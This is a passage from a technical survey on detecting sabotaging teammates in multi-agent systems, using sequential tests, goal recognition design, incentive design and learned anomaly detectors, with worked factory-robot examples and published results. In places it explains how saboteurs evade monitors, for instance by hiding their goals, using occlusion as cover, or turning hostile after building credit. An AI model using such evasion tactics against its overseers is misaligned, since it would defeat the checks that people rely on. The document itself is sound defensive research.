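They also measured this on standard planning problems, with every action visible. In a set of grid-navigation problems, the average wcd was 10.1 for optimal agents and 12.1 for agents that could waste up to three steps. In a set about moving goods between depots, it rose from 1.2 to 8.5. A teammate that can waste a few steps may therefore hide its goal for a fairly long time, even in a task where an optimal teammate would reveal it quickly.

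A softmax teammate could take any route, so every sequence of actions is compatible with every goal. The worst-case count then covers the whole episode, so the designer has to use KL divergence instead. The count still helps the designer find where a competent teammate's routes overlap.

### Redesigning the task

In the grid, the designer can put one barrier in front of the robot's starting cell, which forces the robot to step left or right immediately and lowers the wcd from 4 to 0. With a κ of 0.693, the imperfect robot now steps left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 if it is working for the team, and the reverse if it is a saboteur. The first step provides 0.83 nats of evidence on average, up from 0.46.

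Neither trip gets longer, but the robot now has only 5 shortest routes to the right bay instead of 15. If a pallet or another robot blocks all 5, it has to take a detour that it would not have needed on the open floor.

Keren and colleagues' 2014 method searches for such changes automatically. It removes actions from the task to make the wcd as small as possible, and among the solutions that achieve this, it prefers the one that removes the fewest. To find the wcd for two goals, it plans for two imaginary agents with different goals and gives them a small discount for each step they take together. The discount is too small to make a longer route worthwhile, so the agents stay together for as long as their shortest routes allow. The search then tries removing only actions on the pair of routes it just found, because removing anything else would leave that pair intact.

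The redesign can't make any goal take more steps to reach, which limits what it can achieve. Given half an hour per problem, the search found an improvement in 21% of grid-navigation problems, 47% of problems in a second kind of grid, 14% of package-delivery problems and 9% of block-stacking problems. The average improvement was about 3.4 steps, except in block-stacking, where it was one step.

The 2019 study allowed up to four changes. With every action visible, these changes reduced the wcd by an average of 1.3 steps in grid navigation, where it averaged about ten. They made no difference in the network intrusion or astronaut maintenance problems. The single airport barrier also fails if agents can waste two steps, because they can walk around it and return to the middle. Keren and colleagues needed three barriers to bring the wcd back to zero.

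A team testing for sabotage can relax their rule. It needs to protect the cooperative goal but has no reason to keep sabotage easy, so it can make changes that lengthen only the hostile routes. At the extreme, it could wall off the wrong bay, which would prevent that kind of sabotage without detecting the saboteur.

The team has to pay for better sensors, but they don't restrict anyone's movements. When the observer couldn't see some of the actions in the intrusion problems, removing actions still didn't help, but adding sensors reduced the wcd in 71% of the problems, by an average of 1.7 steps.

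Recent methods are faster and make fewer assumptions about the agent. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict a layout's wcd for a given model of behaviour, then used the network's gradient to choose changes to the layout. On 6 × 6 grids, this reduced the wcd about as much as exhaustive search, in 0.2 seconds instead of 2. On 13 × 13 grids, exhaustive search and the 2014 method each needed more than an hour for a single layout.

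They also tested the method on people, who don't reliably take the shortest route. A model that assumed shortest routes predicted 71% of people's moves in a 6 × 6 grid, and a network trained on other people's moves predicted 84%. The researchers then had 200 people walk through 30 grids, either unchanged or redesigned in one of three ways. People's goals were easiest to infer in the grids that the method had redesigned using the trained network. Kasumba and colleagues allowed up to 20 changes per grid, but that limit alone doesn't prevent routes from getting longer. For a factory, the designer would have to add a limit on route length.

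Redesign can also make goals harder to infer. Pozanco and colleagues show that removing four moves from their grid forces every shortest route to begin with four ambiguous steps. They propose this to protect an agent's privacy, but sending all of a factory's robots down one long corridor can accidentally have much the same effect.

### Choosing the observer's own actions

Most work on inferring goals assumes an observer that only watches. *WoRD* (2026), a method for predicting where a moving agent is headed, explicitly assumes this and also that the agent doesn't react to its observer. But a robot working alongside a suspected teammate can decide where to look, which jobs to hand over and when to get out of the way.

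The simplest decision is where to look. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), an observer places one monitor in a cell, and it triggers if the agent passes through. A monitor directly above the robot's starting cell would be useless, because robots bound for either bay pass through it equally often. A monitor just to the left would trigger on half of the trips to the correct bay and on no shortest route to the wrong one. If it doesn't trigger, the odds of sabotage double.

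In 1959, Herman Chernoff extended Wald's test to observers that choose which experiment to run next. With two hypotheses, the observer runs the experiment expected to give the most evidence for the currently favoured hypothesis if that hypothesis is true, as measured by KL divergence. Szostak and Cohen (2023), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Active Hypothesis Testing*, note that this comes close to minimising the combined penalty for observations and errors as errors become rare.

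In the factory, the observer experiments by assigning the suspect a job. It can leave the suspect in the aisle, send it to the junction, or give it a fragile crate. A cooperative robot mishandles the crate 10% of the time, and a saboteur does so 90% of the time. Under Chernoff's rule, the observer should assign the crate.

| Job | Q-gap | KL divergence in nats | Minimum average actions against a saboteur | Reward lost by then, compared with a cooperative robot |
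|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 0.29 | 0.020 | 208 | 6.0 |
| Junction | 2.00 | 0.83 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Fragile crate | 3.17 | 1.76 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

The last column is the same whichever job the observer picks. At each choice, the saboteur reduces the team's reward by the Q-gap multiplied by the difference between the two robots' probabilities of harm. The evidence from that choice is this loss multiplied by κ, so the team loses 1/κ, or 1.44 units of reward, for each nat of evidence. A more informative job lets the observer reach a verdict sooner, but the saboteur does as much damage in the shorter time.

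This exact equality holds only for two options and a saboteur whose preferences mirror a cooperative robot's. It also ignores overshoot. With whole-number thresholds, the test with the fragile crates takes 3.7 actions on average, with a loss of 9.3 units, and the test at the junction takes 6.5 actions, with a loss of 7.8.

The observer can still get evidence while risking less. It can raise κ by making the choice easier to understand, for instance with labels that are hard to misread. If κ doubles, the observer risks half as much for each nat of evidence. It can also fill the fragile crate with sand, so that the robot believes more is at stake than really is. This works only while the robot doesn't realise it is being tested.

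The other drawbacks of testing mostly affect cooperative robots. If one robot in a hundred is compromised, 99 out of 100 tests take a cooperative robot away from its job.

### Paying the teammate to reveal itself

The team can also create an informative choice by changing the incentives instead of the job. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025) add small payments to particular actions so that agents with different rewards start to behave differently. Every agent gets the same offer because the observer doesn't know which type it is facing.

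Offering two agents the same reward can make them easier to tell apart. Suppose a cooperative robot prefers fetching a part to waiting by 4 units, and a saboteur that hopes to break the part prefers it by 2. With the usual κ, they fetch 94% and 80% of the time, so fetching does little to distinguish them. If the team offers both robots a reward of 3 units for waiting, the cooperative robot prefers fetching by 1 unit and the saboteur prefers waiting by 1 unit. They then fetch 67% and 33% of the time, and the minimum average length of a test against the saboteur drops from 36 actions to 18.

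The robots' preferences still differ by 2 units, but the offer moves the choice to a point where that difference has more effect on what they do. The downside is that the cooperative robot waits a third of the time instead of 6%, and the team pays 3 units whenever a robot waits.

Wei and colleagues choose payments that maximise the KL divergence between two agents' whole paths, then identify the agent by summing log-likelihood ratios. In an 8 × 8 grid, the divergence grew with the payment budget and then levelled off. A harder experiment used five types of agent, which differed in their rewards and in how often their moves went astray, and sensors that missed an agent 5% of the time. The observer identified the type correctly 28.7% of the time without payments and 57.1% of the time with them, compared with 20% for guessing. The payments offered totalled 5.3 units, while reaching a target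 was worth between 0.1 and 4.

None of the five types was hostile to the observer, so the experiment shows only that payments can separate agents with different rewards and skills. The method also works only if the agent wants the payment. A designer can add a bonus to the reward of a robot they control, but an intruder's program may ignore the bonus.

### Pooling observers

More than one team member can watch the suspect, but this helps only if they see different things.

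Two observers who clearly see the same actions have only one set of evidence between them. If they add their sums, they accuse the robot at two net harmful actions instead of four. This raises the false accusation rate from 0.38% to 5.9%, above the 1% target.

A second observer helps when observers make mistakes. If each one independently misreads 10% of actions, a single observer gets 0.50 nats per action on average. Two observers who combine their reports correctly get 0.64 nats, well short of twice as much. No number of observers watching the same action can get more than the 0.83 nats that a perfect view would provide.

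Observers gain more by watching different actions. If shelving hides a random half of the robot's actions from a single observer, a verdict on an outright saboteur takes about 13 actions, counting the hidden ones. If a second observer sees an independent half, together they see three-quarters of the actions, and the verdict takes 8.6. If each observer sees exactly the actions the other misses, it takes 6.5. These figures assume that harmful actions are no more likely than others to be hidden, which would be false if the saboteur used the shelving as cover.

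Szostak and Cohen trained pairs of agents to search for one anomalous process among five, seven or ten. At each step, an agent chose a process to sample or announced its answer, and told its partner only which action it had taken. The agents learned to concentrate on the most suspicious process as the evidence built up. At the same error rate, pairs that could sample every process took 15–20% less time to detect the anomaly than a single agent did. If both agents keep sampling until the end, the pair takes 60–70% more samples in total than a single agent.

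Sharing was more valuable when the agents had different views. In one version, each agent could sample only five of the ten processes, so one of them could never find the anomaly by itself. Both learned to find it with the help of their partner's messages. The noise in these experiments was independent for every sample, even when both agents sampled the same process, but it wouldn't be for two robots watching the same suspect action.

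Observers that reach separate verdicts also have to coordinate their thresholds. Szostak and Cohen describe a 1987 result by Teneketzis for two observers who share a penalty for mistakes: 0 if both are right, 1 if one is wrong, and more than 1 if both are wrong. Each observer's best thresholds depend on the other's, so neither can simply use the thresholds it would have chosen alone.

Pooling takes robots away from other work and uses communication bandwidth. It also makes the team depend on its members' reports, so a compromised observer could clear an accomplice or invent evidence against a cooperative robot.

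## How should false accusations be weighed against late detection?

So far the observer has aimed for 1% false accusations and 5% misses without a stated reason. A team that can estimate how much harm each kind of mistake does can calculate its thresholds from those estimates.

### The prices

The calculation needs the prior probability p that the teammate is adversarial, the cost F of excluding a cooperative teammate, the cost M of clearing an adversarial one, and the cost of each further action the observer watches. That last cost depends on who is being watched, so call it w₀ for a cooperative teammate and w₁ for an adversarial one. If a test takes N₀ and N₁ actions on average in the two cases, then

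average cost = (1−p) × (αF + w₀N₀) + p × (βM + w₁N₁)

*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) gives this formula for online product experiments, with w₀ and w₁ equal. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, also uses one fixed penalty per observation. A single penalty doesn't suit a teammate, because the team loses more while watching a saboteur than while watching a cooperative robot.

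Suppose that excluding a cooperative factory robot loses 100 units of work over the rest of the shift, and that clearing a saboteur leads to 200 units of damage. Watching takes 0.1 units of the observer's time per action. At the junction, an outright saboteur also does 1.2 units of damage per action (a Q-gap of 2, times the 0.6 difference in how often the two robots do harm). So w₀ is 0.1 and w₁ is 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3. The table below gives the best thresholds, found by comparing whole-number pairs. Each row after the first changes one number.

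| Situation | Accuse at (net harmful) | Clear at (net helpful) | False accusations | Misses | Average actions against a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot in 100 adversarial | 6 | 2 | 0.023% | 6.2% | 9.2 |
| Half of robots adversarial | 3 | 5 | 1.6% | 0.10% | 5.0 |
| F rises from 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 0.0014% | 6.2% | 12.3 |
| M rises from 200 to 2,000 | 6 | 4 | 0.024% | 0.39% | 9.9 |
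| w₁ rises from 1.3 to 13 | 5 | 1 | 0.073% | 25% | 5.8 |
| w₀ rises from 0.1 to 1 | no test | no test | 0 | 100% | 0 |

When saboteurs become more common, the observer starts out more suspicious, so both thresholds move by three actions in the same direction. The probabilities of sabotage at which it stops hardly change. With these weights, it accuses the teammate once the probability passes about 97% and clears them once the probability falls below 0.1–0.2%.

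In the fifth row, a more destructive saboteur gets cleared more often because only the damage done during the test goes up, while the damage done after a clearance stays at 200. If both go up tenfold, which is more realistic, the best thresholds are five and four. In the last row, even the best test has an average loss of 2.26 units, while clearing every robot without watching it has an average loss of only 0.01 × 200 = 2. If watching adds that much to the loss and saboteurs are that rare, the team shouldn't test at all.

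At the other extreme, w₀ might be zero because the observer would be there anyway. The observer then never has a reason to clear anyone, so the lower threshold disappears.

### Why two thresholds are still enough

The rule keeps its shape even when the cost of waiting depends on whether the robot is cooperative or a saboteur. Any fixed plan for watching and deciding has one average cost with a cooperative robot and another with a saboteur, so its expected cost, plotted against the probability of sabotage, is a straight line between the two. The lowest cost available at each probability is the lower edge of all these lines, and that edge can only bend downwards. "Accuse now" and "clear now" are straight lines too, so the edge can coincide with each of them only along one unbroken stretch. The observer should keep watching between the two stretches.

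The argument requires only that each cost depend on which hypothesis is true. Schultzberg and Frånberg prove a version for tests with a time limit, where the thresholds can change as the limit approaches. *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) also cites earlier work on observation costs that depend on which hypothesis is true. An observer that has to decide immediately should exclude the robot if the probability of sabotage is above F/(F+M), which is one-third here. Earlier in the shift, the observer requires a probability of 97% because further observations could still change its decision.

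F and M also shrink near the end of a shift, because an excluded robot would miss less work and a saboteur could do less damage.

### When saboteurs are rare

When one robot in a hundred is a saboteur and the thresholds are four and three, only 72% of accusations are right. That share would have been 49% if the test had erred at exactly its target rates of 1% and 5%.

Requiring more evidence fixes this fairly cheaply.

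| Net harmful actions to accuse | Accusations that are right | Average actions against a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 6.5 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 8.1 |
| 6 | 97.6% | 9.8 |

Raising the threshold from four to six means that detecting each saboteur takes an average of 3.3 more actions. Suppose the team tests 10,000 robots, 100 of which are saboteurs. The stricter threshold cuts false accusations from about 38 to about 2, but the saboteurs together take 328 more actions and do 394 more units of damage. The stricter threshold is therefore better if excluding a cooperative robot does more than about 11 units of damage.

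All of this depends on the prior probability that a robot is compromised, which the team must estimate. If only one robot in 1,000 is compromised, accusing at six is right 80% of the time. Schultzberg and Frånberg recommend estimating the equivalent figure from at least 200 past experiments. That would be a small sample for rare sabotage, because even if one robot in 100 were compromised, 200 past tests would include no saboteurs 13% of the time.

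A biased record is worse than a short one. In one simulation, 30% of experiments had a real effect, but the estimated share was about 100% because the record kept only experiments with a statistically significant gain. A factory that kept logs only on robots already under suspicion would similarly overestimate the share working against their team, and would accuse far too readily.

### Many tests give many chances to be wrong

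A team with five cooperative members, each tested afresh in each of 100 episodes, runs 500 tests. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is

1 − (1 − 0.0038)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 85%

If exclusion is permanent, the team will have thrown out 1.6 of its five cooperative members on average. In practice, the errors probably won't be independent. A robot with a worn gripper, for example, would look suspicious in every episode, so most of the false accusations would fall on it.

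The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable overall risk of a false accusation by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each test can have at most a 0.01% risk. In the factory, this means accusing a teammate after seven net harmful actions. With ten times as many tests, each saboteur would take only about 2.8 more actions before being accused.

If a team can accept a rare mistake as long as most accusations are right, it can control the *false discovery rate*, the share of accusations that are false. With a threshold of six, this share stays at 2.4% however many tests the team runs, provided the prior is right. Over 500 tests of cooperative robots, the team still has an 11% chance of making at least one false accusation.

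The last option is for the observer to carry its sum over between episodes instead of restarting. It can do this if a robot's objective stays the same across episodes, and Ville's inequality then covers the whole run as a single test.

| Method | Accuse at | Chance of any false accusation | Average actions against a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4 | 85% | 6.5 |
| False discovery rate | 6 | 11% | 9.8 |
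| Bonferroni | 7 | 3.0% | 11.4 |
| One continuous test per robot, no clearing | 4 | 1.9% | 6.7 |

The continuous test is less attractive than it looks because its delay applies only to a robot that was a saboteur from the start. Suppose an intruder takes over after the robot has made 20 honest choices. By then the robot is ahead by 12 helpful actions on average, so it needs 16 net harmful ones to reach the threshold, which takes about 27 actions. After 100 honest episodes, the observer would barely be able to detect the change. A team that expects takeovers has to restart its tests and accept the drawbacks of one of the corrections.

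### Responses short of exclusion

Excluding a teammate is drastic, and the observer often has a milder response available. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models a network defender who can revoke user certificates, then block suspicious addresses, then shut the gateway to everyone. Each step of waiting earns 1 unit if there is no intruder and loses up to 9 if there is one. Hammar and Stadler prove that, if heavier alert traffic is consistently a sign of intrusion, the best policy takes each response when the probability of an intrusion reaches that response's threshold, and the thresholds never fall from one response to the next. The related *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) puts the least disruptive action first. The same logic should carry over to a suspect robot, although a computer network isn't a teammate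 and the intrusion in the 2021 model starts partway through.

Suppose the team can leave the robot on full duty, restrict it to less delicate jobs, or exclude it. A saboteur on full duty does 1.2 units of damage per action. Restriction loses 0.2 units of work per action and cuts a saboteur's damage to 0.4. Exclusion loses 0.5 units of work per action and stops the damage. If q is the current probability of sabotage, the expected losses per action are 1.2q, 0.2 + 0.4q and 0.5. Full duty has the lowest expected loss when q is below 25%, restriction when it is between 25% and 75%, and exclusion when it is above 75%. If one robot in a hundred is a saboteur, the observer would restrict the robot at three net harmful actions, when q is 39%, and exclude it at five, when q is 91%. At four, when the original test would have led to an accusation, q is 72% and restriction is still the better choice.

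This comparison covers only the next action, so it leaves out what the observer will learn. Confining the robot to the aisle would cut the damage much further, but it would also leave the robot little chance to show good faith, because almost nothing it does there is evidence either way. A cooperative robot confined when the probability is 72% would need about 100 actions in the aisle to bring the probability below 25%, compared with 3.3 at the junction.

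Closer observation avoids that problem but costs more. *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) argues that counting samples is the wrong measure when some observations cost more than others. An observer that misreads 10% of actions gets 0.50 nats of evidence per action, and one with a perfect view gets 0.83. If the better view costs an extra 0.3 units per action, it gives more evidence per unit of expected cost once the probability of sabotage is above about 30%. Below that, the suspect is probably cooperative, so most of the extra cost would go to observing honest work.

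### Teams that act on their beliefs

With enough intermediate responses, thresholds become a continuous policy in which each agent adjusts its actions according to how much it trusts each of the others. Researchers have trained teams to follow such a policy.

Earlier training methods gave agents no explicit estimate of which teammates to distrust. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) made a randomly chosen share of the team hostile in each phase of training, so the remaining agents learned to cope with anything from no adversaries to many. This tends to produce a single cautious policy for every situation.

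Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) added the missing estimate in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. In their model, at most one agent per episode is hostile, and it does as much damage as it can. Every other agent tracks the probability that each teammate is hostile and uses those probabilities to choose its actions. Exact Bayesian updating would require knowing the other agents' policies, so a neural network estimates the probabilities from what the agent has seen. The network is trained on episodes in which it is known which agent, if any, is hostile. They prove that, as time goes to infinity, such a team does at least as well against a worst-case adversary as one that relies only on the prior, but this guarantee is weak for a short episode.

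The experiments used a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft II battle. Averaged over several kinds of attack and malfunction, the method beat the baselines by about 6% in each of the first two and by 25% in StarCraft. In the recorded battles, a hostile unit in a team trained without the beliefs walked forward, and two damaged units retreated as though help had arrived, leaving a third to die. In the team with beliefs, the weak units fell back, a healthy one covered them, and the others concentrated their fire.

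Kazari and Dán object that this prepares a team for only one kind of adversary. Their method, BATPAL (Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning), divides adversaries by severity, the share of the greatest possible damage that each one does. With four types, the first covers severities up to 25%, the second from 25% to 50%, and so on. Training works roughly as follows:

1. Train a normal cooperative team to serve as the reference for measuring severity.
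2. Pick a severity type and a victim, or no adversary at all, and play a batch of episodes.
3. Update the adversary so that it hurts the current team as much as possible while its severity against the reference team stays within its band.
4. Update the network that estimates who is compromised and how severely.
5. Update the team, whose policy takes those estimates as an input.

In the third step, the adversary's goal and its limit come from games against two different teams, so the algorithm plays both sets of games. It also adds a penalty that grows steeply as the adversary nears the edge of its band.

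BATPAL was tested on foraging, on a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, and on two StarCraft battles. The baselines were Li and colleagues' method, two other robust training methods called Gen-Maxmin and RAP, and a standard team with no defence. Gen-Maxmin's adversary attacks only half the time, while RAP trains against a population of worst-case adversaries. Another team, which knew the adversary's type and had trained against it, gave a rough upper limit on how well any defence could do. The table averages the published scores over three attacks that were not used to train any of the robust methods. In two of these attacks, the adversary also tried to look normal. The StarCraft scores are win rates, and the others are rescaled rewards.

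| Method | Foraging | Landmarks | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATPAL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| RAP | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| No defence | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Adversary's type known | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The rescaling makes the foraging gaps look larger than they are, because a score of 0 there corresponds to a reward of 0.40 and a score of 1 to a reward of 0.74. BATPAL also lost some comparisons. In the smaller StarCraft battle, for example, RAP did slightly better against the stealthiest adversary, and both RAP and Gen-Maxmin did clearly better against the mildest type that BATPAL had trained on.

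With no adversary present, BATPAL scored between 0.98 and 1.00 everywhere, at least as well as the undefended team. This is encouraging because its training treated all types as equally likely, which makes adversaries far more common than one in a hundred. Li and colleagues' method scored only 0.59 in foraging with no attack, although they had reported no loss of cooperation in their own foraging game, which was a different size. It is therefore hard to say in general how much mistrust reduces the performance of a team with no adversary.

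To check that the beliefs mattered, Kazari and Dán trained a version without them. In the smaller StarCraft battle, its win rate against the most damaging unseen attack was 33%, compared with 72% for the version with beliefs. Surprisingly, a version that received the true severity type instead of an estimate won only 34%. They suggest that the label gives the attack's severity but not how it behaves. An estimate spread over several types could carry more information about its behavior.

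The method's win rate depends heavily on how many types it divides adversaries into. Against the same attack, it was 16% with three types, 72% with four and 79% with five. Training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as training an undefended team, only slightly longer than the other robust methods took. When three of the ten agents in the larger battle were under coordinated control, no method won any games against the most damaging attack.

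### A verdict or a belief

The case for acting on belief alone begins with the information that a verdict discards. A policy that can respond to every level of suspicion can also imitate any pair of thresholds, so the best such policy can't be worse than the best threshold rule. It also starts protecting the team after the first suspicious action and can relax if the teammate turns out to be clumsy, so a cooperative robot is never permanently excluded because of a run of bad luck.

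But a team that only adjusts leaves the saboteur in place, where it can still do a lot of damage. As the bottom row of the table shows, even a team that knew which type of adversary it faced scored 0.58 in foraging, compared with 1.00 when it had no adversary. Removing a saboteur stops the damage but leaves the team with one member fewer.

Removing a robot is also a discrete act that somebody may have to justify to its owner or to whoever repairs it. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) studies how to divide blame for a team's poor results when the agents' policies are uncertain. One of its requirements, *Blackstone consistency*, is that no agent receives more blame than it would if its policy were known. The paper meets this requirement by assigning each agent the least blame it would receive under any of its plausible policies. Avoiding excess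 blame in this way may leave some of the harm unassigned. Excluding a robot only when the evidence is strong against every plausible cooperative policy follows the same principle.

Schultzberg and Frånberg point out that a verdict based on the likelihood ratio also keeps its limit on false accusations however the team weighed them against late detection when setting the threshold. The neural networks that estimate beliefs in BATPAL and its predecessor have no such limit. They can assign high probability to the wrong answer about a kind of teammate absent from their training, even if their average scores are good.

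A team can use its beliefs to adjust how much it relies on a suspect from the first action, and exclude the suspect only if the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. The observer then has to update its model of a cooperative teammate as the team's reliance changes. Once the others stop handing crates to a suspect, waiting at the junction may be the most helpful thing the suspect can do, and an observer still using the old Q-values would count every wait as sabotage.

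## How well do sequential tests work on trained agents?

The factory example assumes the robots' action probabilities. A trained agent chooses its actions with a neural network, and its teammates usually can't see that network or everything the agent sees. An observer has to learn the action probabilities from earlier episodes, so its test depends on how well it learned them.

Most published detectors learn only how likely a cooperative teammate is to take each action. They check whether the teammate's actions still fit H0, without modeling an adversary's reward, so the designer needs only recordings of ordinary play, which a trained team can produce in any quantity. The same detector can catch a hijacked controller, a corrupted sensor or an attack that nobody anticipated.

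However, a detector with only H0 can't distinguish harmful surprises from harmless ones. Suppose a cooperative robot goes to the right bay 90% of the time, goes to the wrong bay 5% of the time and takes a pointless detour 5% of the time. A saboteur goes to the wrong bay 90% of the time, goes to the right bay 5% of the time and takes the detour 5% of the time. The detector treats the wrong bay and the detour as equally suspicious, because they are equally unlikely under H0. In a test of H0 against H1, the wrong bay adds 2.89 nats of evidence for sabotage and the detour adds nothing. A detector without H1 also can't show that a teammate is cooperative, because it can't measure whether good behaviour is more likely under H0 than under sabotage.

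### Learned models of both sides

None of the experiments below uses an SPRT with one learned policy for H0 and another for H1. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen and How, 2019) comes closest. In its game, an officer watches another agent that is equally likely to be an ally or an enemy. Each type heads for its own base, and the officer can't catch it once it enters a river. Tagging an enemy earns the officer 10 units and tagging an ally loses 20, so an officer who must decide immediately should tag when the probability of an enemy is above about two-thirds. The officer can also give up some reward for a check that identifies the type correctly 80% of the time, which makes one check as informative as one action at the factory junction.

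Shen and How trained a varied set of opponent policies, averaged them into one model for each type, and updated the officer's belief by Bayes' rule after every move. This amounts to summing log-likelihood ratios from even starting odds. Against new opponents trained to beat it, the officer's average reward was −14.4. An officer that used a recurrent network (a neural network that carries a memory from step to step) instead of an explicit belief averaged −17.7. With less varied training opponents, the officer with beliefs scored −11.8 in training but −16.5 against new opponents, barely better than the recurrent officer's −16.8. A learned H1 seems to help mainly when it covers several kinds of enemy.

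Shen and How report rewards but not error rates or delays, so it isn't clear how often the officer tagged an ally. Their model also averages the policies step by step instead of over whole histories, so the officer can't learn which strategy a particular enemy is following. The "ally" in this game is only walking home, so the officer is identifying a stranger rather than judging a teammate.

### Checking a single prediction

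Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed a test for an observer that has one hypothesis about another agent's policy and no alternative. It compares the agent's real actions with simulated ones:

1. After each real action, draw an action from the hypothesised policy in the same situation and add it to a reference sequence. Draw 50 more to extend 50 further simulated sequences.
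2. Score the real sequence and the reference sequence by how well each fits the hypothesis. The test statistic is the average difference between their scores over all the steps so far.
3. Calculate the same statistic for each of the 50 simulated sequences. Their spread shows how large a difference to expect if the hypothesis is right.
4. Fit a curve to that spread, and reject the hypothesis if the curve's height at the real statistic is less than 1% of its peak.

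The observer learns the statistic's distribution during the interaction. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the distribution approaches a bell curve in the long run, but it can lean heavily to one side early on. So they fit a skew-normal curve, which is a bell curve with an adjustable lean.

The experiments tested three scores. The first divides the probability of each chosen action by that of the most probable action, then averages the results. The second measures how far the probability of the chosen action differs from those of other actions the policy might have produced. The third compares how often the agent took each action overall with how often the hypothesis predicted it. This third score can miss a saboteur that delivers cheap parts correctly and fragile ones wrongly, because its overall rate of correct deliveries may still match a cooperative robot's 80%. It did very badly by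 itself in the experiments, where the different behaviours had nearly the same long-run action frequencies.

The main experiment used 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each. The agents followed sequences of random action probabilities, and the observer's hypothesis was correct in half of the runs. With the better scores, the test often gave the correct answer at close to 100% of steps, whether the agent had 2, 10 or 20 actions. When the number of simulated sequences was cut from 50 to 10, the test was still correct about 90% of the time.

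These percentages measure the share of steps at which the test is right, which differs from the usual error rate. A test that takes 100 steps to reject a wrong hypothesis, and then keeps rejecting it, is right at 99% of 10,000 steps but would be useless in a 50-step episode. A test could also reject a correct hypothesis for 100 of those 10,000 steps and lose only one percentage point. If the team removes a teammate at the first rejection, it needs to know the chance that a rejection ever happens, which the experiments don't report.

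The 1% level is also stricter at any one step than it sounds, because a bell curve falls to 1% of its peak height about three standard deviations from the centre, and only 0.24% of values lie further out. But the test is repeated after every action, so the chance of at least one false rejection grows, with no bound such as Ville's inequality to limit it.

Another set of experiments used 78 two-player games with two actions per player, and agents that adapted to each other. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses, but it was much less reliable at rejecting wrong ones, because the observer's own play limited what it saw. One kind of agent followed a decision tree that branched on the observer's past moves, so an observer that always played similarly saw only a few branches and could not detect errors in the others. When the observer acted at random, it saw more of the tree and accuracy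 improved considerably. Accuracy remained fairly low for agents controlled by small neural networks, partly because two different networks sometimes had almost identical action probabilities.

An observer could also run this test on H0 and H1 separately and reject both if the robot is acting at random, whereas the SPRT has to choose one of them. However, the agents in these experiments were synthetic and didn't play on the same team.

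### Predicting a trained teammate's actions

Kazari and colleagues tested their 2023 detector on teams that had learned to cooperate by deep reinforcement learning. After training each team, they trained the detector's recurrent prediction network on 20,000 episodes of normal play. The detector's normality score is close to the logarithm of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's ratio of action probabilities.

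The four tasks were a StarCraft battle with five units, another with ten, a predator–prey chase and a foraging game. One attack took over an agent and chose actions to minimise the team's reward. The other corrupted an agent's observations so that the agent itself picked harmful actions. The researchers ran 400 episodes of each attack and counted an attack as detected once any teammate raised an alarm.

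The table gives the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks detected against the false accusation rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked episode looks more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents | Predator–prey | Foraging |
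|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Corrupted observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

A detector with a high AUC can still make many mistakes if saboteurs are rare, because the team then needs a very low false accusation rate and the AUC averages over all rates. Suppose the suspicion scores of normal and attacked episodes follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.98, a detector that accuses 1% of cooperative teammates catches 72% of saboteurs. With an AUC of 0.873, it catches only 24%. If one teammate in a hundred is compromised, 42% of accusations are correct at the higher AUC and about 20% at the lower one. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but a high AUC still doesn't guarantee that a detector catches most saboteurs at a low false accusation rate.

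The 2023 detector needs a list of possible actions. The 2025 version that Kazari and colleagues built for continuous actions instead predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. The network outputs the expected action μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each part of the action varies and how the parts vary together. The score for an action a is

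z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

This measures how many standard deviations the action lies from the prediction. Rescaling the action by its covariance gives one independent number per dimension, each with an average square of 1. If the prediction is right, the score therefore has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 in every state, where d is the number of dimensions.

The older score has no such fixed level. For a cooperative factory robot, it averages −0.28 at the junction and −0.09 in the aisle, so the robot would look less normal whenever it left the aisle. The constant average is what lets the researchers use CUSUM (short for cumulative sum):

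S(t) = max{0, S(t−1) + (−d/2 − z(t))/√(d/2) − w}

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance w absorbs small fluctuations. S can't fall below zero, so a teammate can't build up credit through good behaviour. This makes the detector suited to attacks that begin partway through an episode.

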